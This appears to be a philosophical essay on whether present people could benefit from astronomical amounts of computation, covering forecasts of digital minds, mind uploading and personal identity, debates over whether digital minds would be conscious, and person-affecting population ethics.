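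These estimates come from people who spend their money on things like houses and holidays, and Bostrom argued in 2003 that future people might have better things to buy. One would be more time to live. Shulman and Bostrom note that a digital mind with more hardware could run faster and fit more subjective years into each calendar year, with gains that stay nearly proportional until the machines approach their physical limits. If humans could buy years of life this way, the health-economics curve from the 2026 paper might be the better guide. On that curve, a ten-thousandth of the resources brings only about 0.1% of the benefit. Present people may therefore have a use for very large amounts of computation, but the best candidate for such a use would require them to become digital.

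### How far human uses reach

While people remain biological, most of the computing they could want would go into machines that do things for them. Shiller, a researcher at Rethink Priorities, has tried to forecast how many of those machines will be digital minds. He counts an AI system as a digital mind if it shows enough of certain observable traits: stable goals, a consistent personality, general intelligence, and the ability to learn and to act in an environment. He chose traits that might make people take a system seriously as a candidate for moral concern. His definition does not require consciousness, and he leaves open whether such systems experience anything. He mostly counts minds by the roles they fill, so a single model that keeps a hundred people company counts as a hundred virtual friends.

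One of Shiller's two methods starts from demand. He lists possible uses for digital minds, including friends, teachers, therapists, office workers, robot helpers and game characters, and estimates how many people or firms would adopt each. The median projections add up to 4.8 million digital minds in 2030, 253 million in 2035 and 1.34 billion in 2050. The averages are much higher, at 265 million in 2030 and 12 billion in 2050, because a few unlikely scenarios contain enormous numbers. He concludes that there could be hundreds of millions of digital minds by the early 2030s and billions by 2050, but these estimates are uncertain by several powers of ten.

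Shiller's other method starts from the supply of chips. In its moderate scenario, one ten-thousandth of the world's AI computing in 2045 could run more than two billion minds, if each needed only as much computing power as a small language model. The median demand for that year is 874 million. Shiller therefore expects human interest, comfort and need to limit the number of minds more than computing capacity does. He assumes that a virtual friend would be active for about six hours a week, since few people spend more time than that with their friends. Someone who already has a good therapist has little or no use for more.

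The forecast stops at 2050, and Shiller warns that very advanced AI could upset it well before then. But even if demand grew enormously, it could still be small on Bostrom's scale. If each of today's eight billion people had a thousand digital assistants, each running constantly at 10¹⁷ operations per second, together they would need 8 × 10²⁹ operations per second, less than a trillionth of the output of one star-powered computer.

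Shiller names some uses of computation that human needs might not limit. Mathematics and biochemistry could perhaps absorb any amount of computing, but present people can benefit only from the results they get to use or understand, and those benefits may level off like any others. Another possible use is creating what Shiller calls simulants, digital minds that live whole lives in simulated worlds. People might create some for entertainment or to study how societies work, and there could be far more of them than anyone had time to watch. Any good in the life of a simulant nobody watches would have to be good for the simulant.

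## Whether present people could become digital minds

The objection treats present people and digital minds as separate groups. If some people alive today could move into computers, part of the computation would be their own lives, and premise 2, that present people would gain nothing from the computation, would be false.

Moving a person's mind to a computer is usually called uploading. Suppose technicians offer to make a whole brain emulation of a retired violinist who is dying. The emulation will have the violinist's memories and may be conscious, as most arguments about survival assume. The violinist still has to decide whether they would go on living as the emulation or only leave behind a very good imitation.

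### Three ways to upload Dave

The philosopher David Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, describes three procedures:

- In destructive uploading, technicians freeze the brain, slice it, record the neurons and their connections layer by layer, and load the result into a computer model.
- In gradual uploading, tiny devices each learn to imitate one neuron and then take its place, until nothing biological remains. The devices might pass the work to an outside computer by radio.
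- In nondestructive uploading, a scanner records the brain in enough detail from outside and leaves it unharmed. When Chalmers wrote, no such scanner was in prospect.

The existence of an exact copy does not settle whether the original person survives. Chalmers imagines a twin who matches him molecule for molecule and has the same kinds of experience. If somebody killed Chalmers, he would be dead even though the twin was still alive.

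Philosophers disagree about what else survival requires. On psychological accounts, a person survives if somebody later has the right mental continuity with them, through memories, intentions and character that derive from theirs. An upload could have this continuity. On bodily accounts, a person survives only as long as their living body does, or at least enough of their brain. Becker's remark that we are our bodies fits these accounts. If it is right, a scan that destroys the violinist's brain and body kills the violinist, no matter how well the program plays.

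Chalmers cites a 2009 survey of 931 professional philosophers about a similar case, a machine that destroys a person and rebuilds them from new matter. Overall, 38% accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and 31% that the person dies. Those who held a psychological account of personal identity favoured survival by 67% to 22%, while those who held a biological account favoured death by 70% to 12%.

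He gives an argument on each side. Suppose a nondestructive scan leaves Dave's original body, BioDave, alive and creates DigiDave in a computer. BioDave seems to be Dave. He keeps Dave's house and friends, and DigiDave looks like a copy. If DigiDave is only a copy when BioDave lives, it is hard to see how killing BioDave could turn DigiDave into Dave, so destructive uploading looks like death.

One answer is that Dave is whoever continues him most closely, so DigiDave is Dave only if BioDave is gone. Oddly, Dave's survival then depends on what happens to somebody else. Chalmers thinks an optimist would do better to treat the case as fission, in which one person divides into two, as if a surgeon had put each half of Dave's brain into a new body. Dave could then survive as both without being strictly identical to either.

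The argument that a person could survive becoming digital starts with gradual replacement. Chalmers imagines surgeons replacing 1% of Dave's brain each month with circuits that do the same job. Dave is surely still Dave after one month, and if no single step kills him, he is still Dave after 100. One could object that he dies gradually, but then the ordinary turnover of matter in our brains may be gradually killing us too. Chalmers next imagines the process taking hours, then seconds, then no time at all. If Dave survives the slow version, it is hard to say how fast the replacement would have to be to kill him.

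Chalmers leans towards thinking that people would survive destructive uploading, but he is unsure enough that he would hesitate to try it. He is reasonably confident that people would survive gradual uploading, and says he would happily choose it over life in an increasingly slow biological body.

### Weber's case against copying

In *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading*, the philosopher Clas Weber argues that a person can survive the gradual replacement of their neurons with artificial ones, but not a scan followed by a copy. He is answering Wiley and Koene (2015), who argue in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy* that a person survives both procedures or neither. They imagine surgeons replacing every neuron in an instant. This seems to be gradual replacement done very fast, but it produces the same artificial brain as a scan and copy would,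 only closer to where the old brain was. They think neither speed nor distance could determine whether a person survives.

Weber replies that speed seems to matter for ordinary objects. If a garage replaces a car's parts over many years, the owner still has the old car, but if it throws them all out in a day and assembles the same model from new parts, the owner has a new one. He thinks this is because an object lasts only if its earlier states cause its later ones from within, which philosophers call immanent causation. A new part becomes part of the object by working among the old parts for a while.

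He illustrates this with an object of 100 parts, in which a new part takes three units of time to settle in. If one part changes per unit of time, 97 are settled at any moment. If ten change per unit, 70 are settled, and if all of them change at once, none are. In gradual uploading, therefore, a single brain slowly turns into silicon, while scan-and-copy destroys one brain and builds another.

The scan kills the patient only if people need to keep the same brain to survive. Weber favours a mental account in which continuity counts only if one lasting piece of hardware sustains it. Someone who thinks any reliable cause of continuity is enough has no reason to fear the scan. Weber also concedes that his view requires either a sharp line between survivable and deadly speeds or a range of speeds at which there is no definite answer. Chalmers doubts how far examples like rebuilt ships apply to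 people, because whether a rebuilt ship is the same ship may be partly a question about words, while whether I survive seems to be a deeper question.

Weber's view would make it much harder for anyone alive today to use the stars. Gradual replacement can leave a person with a silicon brain in a human skull, and every later move to larger hardware would have to be gradual too. People could not travel between stars as radio signals, because the receiver would only build a copy.

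### Parfit on what matters

Derek Parfit thought that people who ask whether the copy would really be them are worrying about the wrong thing. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he imagines a Teletransporter that destroys a traveller on Earth and builds a replica on Mars. Later, a new scanner leaves the traveller alive but damages his heart, so he will die within days. He talks over an intercom to his replica, who loves the traveller's wife, will help bring up the children and will finish the traveller's book. Most people think the man on Earth faces something nearly as bad as ordinary death, but Parfit denies this.

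Parfit imagines a range of operations in which surgeons replace 1%, 50%, 99% or all of a person's cells with exact duplicates. Anyone who thinks the person survives the smallest operation and dies in the largest must either believe in a critical percentage somewhere between or accept that some cases have no answer. No experiment could find the percentage, because every patient would wake up convinced of having survived. Parfit concludes that "is it still me?" is an empty question in the middle cases, because once we know how much of the brain and the psychology carries over, there is nothing further to discover.

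Parfit thinks that if identity can be empty in this way, it cannot be what makes survival worth having. He thinks psychological connection matters instead, and a replica has that, so being destroyed and replicated is "about as good as ordinary survival". Parfit's replicas are made of flesh, but Chalmers notes that the reasoning extends naturally to uploads. On this view, all three procedures could give Dave what he wants from survival, even if nobody settles which of the resulting people is Dave.

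The technology would still have to arrive in time. Chalmers mentions freezing the brain shortly after death in the hope that someone can later scan or revive it, but nobody knows whether it would retain enough information. More speculatively, a superintelligent AI might reconstruct a dead person from medical scans, recordings, writings and the memories of friends.

### A thousand years in a calendar year

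People could use far more computation if they were uploaded, because the extra capacity could go toward running their own lives. Shulman and Bostrom note that computer clocks already run millions of times faster than neurons fire, and expect digital minds could think at least thousands of times faster than humans.

A mind that runs 1,000 times faster lives 1,000 subjective years in one calendar year. It would live the 1,400 years that Bostrom hoped for from rejuvenation medicine in less than seventeen months. Using his figure of 10¹⁸ operations per second for an emulation, it would need 10²¹, as much as a thousand emulations at ordinary speed. Shulman and Bostrom argue that subjective time is the right measure of what someone gains from a longer life. The extra years also go to a person who already exists, so someone with a person-affecting view can count them as a benefit.

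An upload running at 1,000 times normal speed would wait nearly 17 minutes for each second that a biological friend spent talking, so it would need company as fast as itself. But uploads could change speed. Karnofsky (2021), in *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal*, imagines people who run fast to finish a job and then retire to a slower, cheaper life. He also suggests that someone could send a sped-up copy to spend several years meditating and learn from the copy whether it was worthwhile. The original gains only the advice if the copy is someone else, but may also have a stake in the copy's years if Parfit is right.

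### How many of the lives could be ours

Even very fast uploads would use little of Bostrom's total of 10⁵⁸ lives. Divided equally among the eight billion people now alive, that total would give each person about 10⁴⁸ centuries of experience. The table shows how much they could live through if everyone uploaded. Its longest period, 10¹⁸ seconds, is about 30 billion years, the time Bostrom allowed for a typical star to shine.

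| What each person does | Century-long lives, all people together | Share of 10⁵⁸ |
|---|---|---|
| Runs at ordinary speed for a century | 8 × 10⁹ | 8 × 10⁻⁴⁹ |
| Runs 1,000 times faster for a century | 8 × 10¹² | 8 × 10⁻⁴⁶ |
| Runs a million times faster for 10¹⁸ seconds | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 2.5 × 10⁻³⁴ |
| Does the same with 4 × 10³³ copies | 10⁵⁸ | all of it |

Speeding everyone up a million-fold would take 8 × 10³³ operations per second, less than a ten-trillionth of what Bostrom thought a single star could power.

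People might use more computation by becoming larger minds. Chalmers thinks someone could survive a complete overhaul of their mental architecture if it happened one component at a time and each stage had reasonable psychological continuity with the one before. But light takes years to travel between neighbouring stars, so a mind spread over several stars would think extremely slowly. If every person alive today grew into a mind that used the whole output of one star, they would use eight billion of the 10²⁰ stars, less than a ten-billionth of the total.

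It is also unclear how much of a very long life would benefit the person who began it. Briggs and Nolan, in *Utility Monsters for the Fission Age*, discuss the philosopher David Lewis's version of Methuselah, who lives for 969 years and whose memories, ambitions and personality change completely every 137 years. An upload that changed at that rate for 30 billion years, at a million times normal speed, would change completely more than 200 trillion times. If an unbroken chain of small changes is enough to remain the same person, all those years belong to the person who uploaded. If the benefit depends on a direct connection to one's present memories and aims, it fades within a few centuries. Software might preserve old memories better than a brain does, but a mind that never changed much would have less use for the time.

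### Whether every copy would be you

Present people could live most of the 10⁵⁸ lives only by being copied. *Digital minds are most of what matters* suggests in a footnote that each of your digital successors might count as you for purposes of self-interest, however many there were. Creating many of them would then be very good even on a person-affecting view.

Gustafsson (2022) gives the idea some support in *Do Lefty and Righty Matter More Than Lefty Alone?*. He considers a patient whose brain halves go to two recipients, and argues that it is better for the patient if both transplants succeed than if only one does, provided both recipients have good lives. The main alternative, that the patient's benefit is the average of the two lives, has a consequence that is hard to believe. If one recipient lives for 40 years and the other for 20, the average is 30, so the patient would have done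 better if the 20-year recipient's transplant had failed.

Even if two successors are better than one, it doesn't follow that the benefit grows in proportion for 10³³ of them. The footnote's argument also requires psychological continuity to be enough, however the copy came about. Weber would deny this, and Shulman and Bostrom leave open whether an exact copy is a new person or the same person running a second time. Walker, in *Personal Identity and Uploading*, takes a middle position, that uploading preserves the type of person you are, as a reprint preserves a novel, but loses the particular one. Walker thinks preserving the type may be worth that loss. Goldwater, in *Uploads, Faxes, and You*, argues that uploading is possible only if a mind is an abstract thing of this sort, which leading theories of identity deny. On that view, Goldwater argues, a person could have as many instances as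 a book has copies. But printing a million copies of a novel doesn't make it longer or better, so even on this view it is unclear how the millionth copy of you would benefit you.

Another difficulty arises when several people have to share. In a case from Briggs and Nolan, six friends are about to divide a pie when one of them announces an appointment to split into 100 people next week. Lewis held that people who later separate were distinct all along and had shared a body. If so, 100 people already share that friend's body. If they get the whole pie, the other five friends lose 160 units of enjoyment and the 100 gain 3,100, so anyone who simply adds up benefits to people must give it to them. The footnote does not depend on Lewis's theory, but it has a similar problem. If every future copy adds to what is at stake for me now, whoever plans to make the most copies has the strongest claim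 on everyone else's resources.

Here too, Parfit's work is awkward support for the footnote's argument. Parfit (1982), in *Personal Identity and Rationality*, argues that his view of identity makes "Classical Prudence", one of the main conceptions of rationality, indefensible, while the footnote uses much the same view to extend prudence to successors without limit. It is also doubtful that many people would care about their copies in this way. Dave might pay a great deal for one upload if the alternative were death. He would probably pay much less for a second, and it is hard to imagine him giving up a year's salary to add a thousand more in a galaxy he will never hear from.

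Another post on the same forum guesses that most future digital minds will be uploaded humans. It argues that civilisation will have solved nearly all its practical problems within a few million years, and that most computing will then go to the enjoyment of people who have moved into digital form. Even if that is right, nearly all of those people would be born long after everyone alive today, unless present people had copied themselves on an enormous scale. For premise 2, neither an uploaded human born a million years from now nor a mind designed from scratch counts as a present person.

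## Whether digital minds would have experiences of their own

Nearly all the minds in Bostrom's future would be minds that don't exist today, so most of the computation's benefits would have to go to them. If they plan, joke and write string quartets but feel nothing, the objection may hold in its strongest form, which is that the computation is good for no one.

A being is conscious if there is something it is like to be that being, as there is for a person tasting a lemon but presumably not for the lemon. Sentience is the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. Most philosophers who write about the moral status of AI focus on sentience, as Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) note in *Artificial Persons*, because it is easier to see what we might owe to a being in pain than to one whose experiences are all neutral.

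Functionalism is the view that the right organisation is enough for a mind. For a functionalist, pain is whatever state is caused by injury and causes wincing, avoidance and a wish for it to stop. On this view, anything with such a state is in pain, whatever it is made of. Computational functionalists add that the relevant organisation is a computation, so a computer running the right program would be conscious.

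Whether a digital mind could be conscious is a separate question from whether the mind is physical. Chalmers thinks consciousness is something beyond the physical, but he expects a sufficiently exact emulation to be conscious because he thinks the laws of nature tie experience to how a system is organised. The philosopher Ned Block thinks the mind is physical but doubts that anything other than a biological brain could be conscious.

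### Replacing neurons one at a time

The story in which surgeons replace Dave's brain piece by piece helped to test whether Dave would survive. Chalmers had used much the same story in the 1990s to argue that experience would survive too.

In this version the surgeons replace one neuron at a time with a chip that gives the same outputs for the same inputs. The rest of Dave's brain receives the signals it would have received anyway, so he behaves as he would have done. If silicon cannot support experience, Dave's experience must either vanish when one particular chip is installed or fade along the way. It is hard to believe that replacing one neuron among tens of billions could end his experience. If his experience fades, at the halfway point he sees a washed-out pink where he used to see bright red, yet sincerely insists that the red is as bright as ever. He is thinking as clearly as ever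 but is badly wrong about what he is experiencing. Chalmers finds this too implausible to accept and concludes that Dave's experience stays the same throughout.

Opponents argue that a person could lose experience in this way while thinking and behaving as before. Lerchner (2026), in *The Abstraction Fallacy*, points out that a neuron is a living cell that takes part in the body's chemistry as well as sending electrical signals, and a chip that copies its firing leaves the rest out. On his view, Dave loses his experience because the surgeons have removed what produced it.

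People can be wrong about their own experience. Some patients who go blind after a stroke insist that they can still see. But they have brain damage that explains the mistake, while Dave's reasoning, memory and attention all work as before. His case would be much stranger than theirs, though that does not make it impossible.

Even if the argument works, it applies only to minds that copy the organisation of a brain. It gives no reason to think that an artificial mathematician designed from scratch would feel anything. Its conclusion is also about a brain made of chips, and extending that to a program on an ordinary computer requires a further step.

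### Whether consciousness needs life

The neuroscientist Anil Seth thinks that consciousness is more likely to be a property of life than of computation. Seth (2026) grants in *The Mythology Of Conscious AI* that AI systems are arguably intelligent already and will get smarter, but he treats consciousness as a separate matter. Lerchner describes Seth and Block as holding that experience may depend on the processes by which living things maintain themselves.

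The idea that experience depends on having a living body has some appeal. A brain is made of cells that must constantly feed and repair themselves, and one of its main jobs is to keep the body within the narrow limits in which it can live. Hunger, breathlessness and fear all seem to be part of that job. A computer doesn't have to keep a body alive, and someone can switch it off for a year and then resume the same program where it stopped, which nobody can do with a human brain.

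Every being we know to be conscious is alive, made of carbon and descended from other animals, and nobody knows which of these facts matters. *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) surveyed experts, whose reasons for thinking digital consciousness possible included the lack of any evidence that consciousness requires biology and the suspicion that such a requirement is parochial. The lack of evidence is a weak reason on its own, since there is also no evidence that anything non-living is conscious.

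A better reply is to ask what being alive contributes to experience. If the body matters because of the signals it sends the brain, engineers could emulate the body too, including a blood-sugar level for the emulated brain to keep steady. Someone who agrees with Seth can answer that a simulated metabolism keeps nothing alive, but then the argument depends on the general claim that simulations lack something essential in whatever they simulate.

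Seth's thesis is also a claim about probability. It makes consciousness in digital minds less likely but does not rule it out, and how to act on the remaining probability is a separate question.

### Lerchner's mapmaker

Lerchner, who works at Google DeepMind, argues that no computation could produce consciousness, even in principle, because nothing counts as a computation until a conscious being has interpreted it.

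His argument starts from the usual account of what it is for a machine to compute. A device passes from one physical state, *p*, to another, *p′*. A computation passes from one abstract state, *A*, to another, *A′*. The device carries out the computation if there is a mapping *f* such that

*f*(*p*) = *A* and *f*(*p′*) = *A′*

Lerchner asks where *f* comes from. Physics can explain why a transistor settles at a stable voltage, but not why that voltage should count as a 1. A rise from 2.0 to 2.1 volts physically changes the chip but not the computation, because an engineer has decided to treat the two voltages alike. The same series of voltages could stand for a melody, the melody played backwards or a list of share prices.

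The mapping therefore needs what Lerchner calls a mapmaker, an agent who already has experiences and has formed concepts from them. Lerchner thinks that certain kinds of physical process produce consciousness directly, that conscious beings then form concepts, and that computation comes last. Functionalists suppose instead that physics gives rise to computation, and computation to consciousness. If he is right, they have the order backwards. A computer can simulate photosynthesis in perfect detail without making any glucose, and he thinks a simulated brain would likewise produce no experience.

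Functionalists can reply that their view does not depend on the labels. On the mechanistic view of computation, which Lerchner attributes to the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini, what a device computes depends on how its parts are organised, whether or not anyone interprets them. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) defends Lerchner by arguing that this view still treats physically different machines as doing the same thing, and that somebody has to decide which differences to ignore.

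That defence is mistaken because grouping things together doesn't make them alike. A locksmith who calls a brass key and a steel key the same key is ignoring a difference between them, but both could open the same lock even if there were no locksmiths. Likewise, if consciousness depends on a pattern of causes, the pattern could exist in a machine before anyone described it.

Lerchner also argues that the meaning of a computer's symbols has no effect on what the computer does. A logic gate switches because a voltage crosses a threshold, not because anything hurts. But a neuron also fires when the voltage across its membrane crosses a threshold. Lerchner answers that in a brain the physical process is itself the experience, so pain does have effects. A functionalist can make the same claim about a suitably organised chip, and a definition of computation cannot settle who is right.

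Simulated photosynthesis makes no glucose, but this does not settle whether digital minds would have experiences, because some simulations do produce the same result as the real thing. A simulated pocket calculator, for example, can find the square root of 1,369. Lerchner thinks a simulation cannot produce experience, just as it cannot produce glucose, while functionalists think experience is more like the square root.

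A LessWrong post replying to Lerchner, *computation enables action exploding the simulation fallacy*, begins with the objection that there is "nothing magical about biological brains". Lerchner can agree, since he says that a non-biological system might be conscious if it had the right physical constitution and did not merely run the right program. A civilisation that accepted his argument could therefore use its starlight to power a great many artificial brains that were not digital minds.

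### Whether the hardware matters

Someone can accept that chips could replace neurons and still deny that a program could. After the last operation, Dave has billions of chips connected as his neurons were. In an ordinary computer, far fewer processors take turns calculating what each simulated neuron would do and store the results in memory.

This difference is decisive in integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi has developed since the early 2000s. The theory identifies consciousness with integrated information, or Φ (phi). Roughly, Φ measures how much the parts of a physical system affect one another as a whole, beyond what they would do separately. A brain should have a high Φ because of its dense feedback connections. Conventional computer hardware breaks up into many small pieces with little integration, largely regardless of the program it runs. On this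 theory, an emulation could talk and act exactly like the violinist while the computer running it had almost no consciousness.

Critics of integrated information theory argue that it has absurd implications. A large enough grid of simple logic gates, connected in the right way, would have a higher Φ than a human brain, and so would be more conscious according to the theory, even if it did nothing intelligent. Defenders have accepted this implication, but many people think it shows that the theory is mistaken.

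The verdict also applies only to computers as engineers build them now. They could instead build hardware with physical feedback like a brain's, which might be conscious according to the theory. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), a survey of objections to digital consciousness, notes that a person can reject computational functionalism and still think that digital systems with the right architecture could be conscious. A person can also accept computational functionalism but deny that today's kinds of digital hardware could support consciousness.

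The survey expressly does not argue that, with so many objections available, at least one is probably sound. Its authors disagree about how good the objections are. The objections are also not independent. Seth's supporters and Lerchner both rely on the claim that a simulation lacks something essential, and if that claim is false, both positions become much weaker.

### What experts expected in 2025

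Caviola and Saad's survey gives some idea of how people who study the subject weigh all this. In February and March 2025 they questioned 67 people: 18 digital minds researchers, 18 people in AI research and policy, 20 philosophers, scientists and other academics, 7 professional forecasters and 4 people with no specific expertise. They recruited participants through research groups, academic networks, AI organisations and personal contacts, and by approaching people who had published on consciousness and AI welfare.

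The questionnaire *Forecasting digital minds takeoff scenarios* (2025) defined "digital mind" more narrowly than most writers do, as a computer system capable of subjective experience. For example, a brain emulation that could experience what a human experiences would count, but an AI system that detected colours and shapes without experiencing them would not. The questionnaire also asked respondents to consider only systems with a capacity for welfare at least roughly equal to a typical human's.

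The median respondent thought it 90% likely that conscious computers are possible in principle, and the most common answer was 100%. The median probability that someone will ever create one was 73%, with medians of 20% by 2030, 40% by 2040, 50% by 2050 and 65% by 2100. Respondents thought brain simulations were the kind of system most likely to be capable of experience, but that the first conscious computer would probably be a product of machine learning.

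Caviola and Saad then asked respondents to assume that the first digital mind is a machine-learning system created by 2040, and to say how soon the combined welfare capacity of all such minds would match that of various human populations. Welfare capacity is how much a being can be benefited or harmed, so a large total could mean a great deal of happiness or misery.

| Number of humans matched | Median time after the first | Average time, leaving out "never" |
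|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 year | 12.9 years |
| 1 million | 2 years | 33.2 years |
| 1 billion | 5 years | 89.2 years |
| 1 trillion | 10 years | 497.6 years |

The averages are much higher because a few respondents expected growth to take centuries. The last median seems short given Shiller's forecast of computing power. A trillion minds at 10¹⁵ operations per second each would need 10²⁷ in total, about 50 times what all the world's AI chips might perform in 2050. One respondent made the same calculation but thought more efficient software could make up the difference.

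On the same assumption, respondents rated how well these minds would be doing overall ten years after the first one appeared. On a scale from 1 (strongly negative) to 7 (strongly positive), with 4 as neutral, the median was 5 and the average 4.4. One in five expected the total to be negative. Optimists thought developers might design digital minds to be happy, or that happy ones might work better. Pessimists feared people would treat them as tools, or that training would be painful. Only 52 of the 67 respondents answered the question. It also covers just one decade on Earth, a tiny part of the period that concerned Bostrom.

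Caviola and Saad warn that people who find digital minds plausible or important were probably overrepresented among respondents. Most respondents had some connection to communities that take the idea seriously, such as effective altruism and AI safety. This may have raised the probabilities and shortened the timelines, although people may also become more concerned because they have studied good arguments. The mix of professions clearly affected the results, since the median probability for 2040 was about 50% among AI experts and digital-minds researchers, 35% among philosophers and scientists, and 15% among the seven forecasters.

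Other features of the survey lowered its estimates. Respondents had to leave out conscious systems with less than human capacity for welfare, and many allowed for the chance that a catastrophe would happen before digital minds were created. A larger survey by Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues found similar expectations among 582 AI researchers, whose median estimate was a 70% chance that AI systems with subjective experience would exist by 2100. The public is more doubtful that such systems are possible. In a study by Ladak and Caviola, 25% of people thought that AI could one day have real feelings, 44% thought it never could and 31% were unsure.

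None of these people had a test for consciousness in a machine. The 90% figure shows that most of them find something like functionalism convincing. It supports the claim that an emulation would feel something only as far as the arguments that convinced them do.

### Moral status without experience

A digital mind might matter even if it felt nothing. Some philosophers think a being is worse off when it fails to get what it wants, whether or not it feels disappointed. A program that runs an observatory might spend 40 years on a catalogue of stars, defending the project in meetings and changing its plans when a telescope fails. If these philosophers are right and the program really has desires, deleting the catalogue would be bad for the program.

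Others base moral status on agency, the ability to pursue goals and reflect on them. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar develop a version of this view from John Rawls's political philosophy. For Rawls, a person in the political sense is someone with two "moral powers": a sense of justice, and a conception of a good life that they can pursue and revise. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that neither power requires sentience, so an AI system with both would be a person with claims of its own, though not necessarily with the same rights as a human. They do not think any present system qualifies, or that the powers will appear unless developers deliberately build them.

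The usual reply is that a being without sentience has no welfare. On this view, pleasure is good in itself and pain is bad in itself for whoever feels them, and the fate of a star catalogue can matter to the program only if the program is sentient. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar expect this reply and think it misses most of what we owe to one another. They argue that respecting people involves more than sparing them bad feelings, and that human dignity rests on our ability to reason and act morally, not on qualities we share with animals such as shrimp.

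People can be harmed in ways they never feel. If a man's friends secretly despise him, his life seems to go worse even if he never finds out. But the familiar examples of unfelt harm all involve sentient victims, so they leave open whether a being must be sentient to be harmed. Most of Caviola and Saad's respondents thought it must, and their median probability that a computer without experience could have welfare was 10%. However, several admitted that they had barely thought about the question, and few discussed the arguments on the other side.

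These theories affect the objection differently. If satisfied desires are good for a mind that feels nothing, an unconscious digital mind could have a good life, so the computation could be good for someone. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar's argument, by contrast, is about what we would owe to artificial persons who exist, and it does not imply that we have any reason to fill galaxies with them.

In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson also proposes a morality for emulations that makes no reference to experience. He opposes the irreversible destruction of knowledge, thoughts and perspectives, except perhaps by their owner, and considers it worse when they are more valuable or harder to replace. On this view, deleting the last copy of an emulation would be murder, but deleting one of several identical copies would be at worst like damaging property.

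Humans may differ from digital minds because it may be impossible to back up a human. An unknown quantum state cannot be copied exactly. If a brain's choices depend on such states, no scanner could make a perfect copy without destroying the original. Aaronson regards this as an open scientific question and says he is sceptical of the larger theory it belongs to.

His rule would greatly reduce the value of running the same emulation a trillion times, but not the value of running a trillion different ones. Copies also become different once they start to lead separate lives. After a year, each would have memories that no backup contained. A more serious problem is that the rule covers loss but not suffering. If an emulation can feel pain, storing an identical copy elsewhere does not relieve that pain.

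Belrose (2026) argues in *AIs are not people* that no AI can ever be conscious, because programs can be copied, reset and repeated, while every organism is a unique individual that cannot go back. Belrose also rejects the idea that material is irrelevant to moral status, pointing out that nobody builds bridges out of breadsticks. But a functionalist would also reject breadsticks, because they cannot do a bridge's job. And if a machine could duplicate and reset human beings, a person who had been through it would still feel a toothache, so the fact that something can be copied and reset does not show that it lacks consciousness.

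### A future that nobody feels

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagined a society full of technological marvels with nobody left to enjoy them, and compared it to a Disneyland without children. In *The importance of getting digital consciousness right*, Shiller (2022) worries about the same outcome, a future of zombies.

Shiller thinks companies may sell convincing artificial friends well before experts agree about consciousness. People would become attached to these friends and want the law to protect them. It would then be hard to persuade anybody that their friends feel nothing, and developers would have little reason to look for designs that are more likely to be conscious. The easiest way to make a machine seem conscious may not actually make it conscious, so the future could be full of systems that appear to fall in love and pursue their ambitions, with no one experiencing any of it.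 Shiller calls this a cousin of existential risk and thinks it might be as important to avoid as human extinction.

If the first uploads reported that life in the computer was wonderful, their friends might choose to follow, until no biological people were left. But those reports would not settle whether anyone had survived to experience it. An emulation of a person would copy the processes that made that person talk about feelings, so it would talk about them whether or not it had any. *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) uses the term "AI Consciousness Fallacy" for inferring from a convincing first-person performance that someone is having the experiences described. It accepts that first-person reports can be strong evidence, and that engineers might one day build something conscious.

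The objector and Shiller can agree that a zombie future would be good for no one. Shiller, though, thinks that the quadrillions of lives that longtermists hope for would mostly be digital, so a zombie future would waste an enormous opportunity. An objector who is sure that digital minds feel nothing thinks that the opportunity never existed. (Someone who cares only about preventing suffering might even prefer the zombies, since they could not suffer.)

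Aaron Bergman, commenting on Shiller's post, worried more about the opposite mistake, in which people take digital minds for mere tools and cause them suffering on an astronomical scale. Shiller thought this much less likely. He regards suffering as a specialised state that natural selection produced to deal with animals' particular limitations, and doubts that engineers would create it by accident. But he called both possibilities speculative and was wary of saying which should worry us more.

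## Whether lives that have not begun give us reasons

Even if digital minds would be conscious and have happy lives, an objector can still deny that this gives anyone a reason to create them. Philosophers have argued about this for more than fifty years, usually with children as the example.

### Making people happy

Narveson (1967), in *Utilitarianism and New Generations*, argued that utilitarianism does not oblige people to have as many children as they can, even if each child would have more happiness than misery. Critics used to complain that it does, but Narveson replied that they had misread the doctrine. On his reading, "everyone should be as happy as possible" means that if a person exists, that person should be as happy as possible, which leaves open how many people there should be.

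Narveson imagined the king of Fervia announcing that the general happiness of the Fervians is about to rise, because a city of very happy Martians will soon join the country. The average would go up, but no existing Fervian would be happier. He thought the case for having happy children relied on the same trick. If 99 people each have a happiness of 1 and a couple has a child with a happiness of 2, the average rises to 1.01, but none of the 99 is happier. The child is not happier as a result of being born either, because there was no earlier, less happy child to compare it with.

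Narveson concluded that the size of the population is a matter of taste, except where newcomers affect other people. He later put this view as a slogan: we favour making people happy but are neutral about making happy people. On this view, whether to start a simulated town full of happy people who will never contact us would also be a matter of taste.

Narveson has since given up utilitarianism and qualified the slogan. In *Population and Having Children Now*, he accepts that good lives are normally a good thing, and that this gives us some reason to bring people into existence. He still denies that anyone has a duty to do so, or that creating people benefits them. He says the goodness of those lives should matter to the rest of us because benevolent people like there to be happy people, and because new people are usually useful to those around them. An objector who has no feelings about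 minds in other galaxies, and will never trade with them, could dismiss both answers. But the objection depends on a stronger claim, which Narveson no longer makes, that happy lives give us no reason at all to create them.

### Which people count

Anyone who holds a person-affecting view has to decide whose welfare matters. Greaves, in *Population axiology*, a survey of theories about how to rank populations, describes these options:

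- Presentism counts only people who exist now.
- Necessitarianism counts only people who will exist whichever option we choose.
- Actualism counts everyone who ever actually exists, but nobody who merely could have existed.

All of these views imply that a couple who decide not to have a child have neglected nobody who counts. The views differ on whether people who will live in the future count.

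Presentism is the hardest view to believe. Suppose a company is certain to start a simulated city in 2150, and a setting we choose today will determine whether its residents live in bliss or in agony. None of the residents exists yet, so presentism implies that the two settings are equally good. Greaves calls the same conclusion about future humans obviously absurd, and finds few, if any, serious defenders of presentism.

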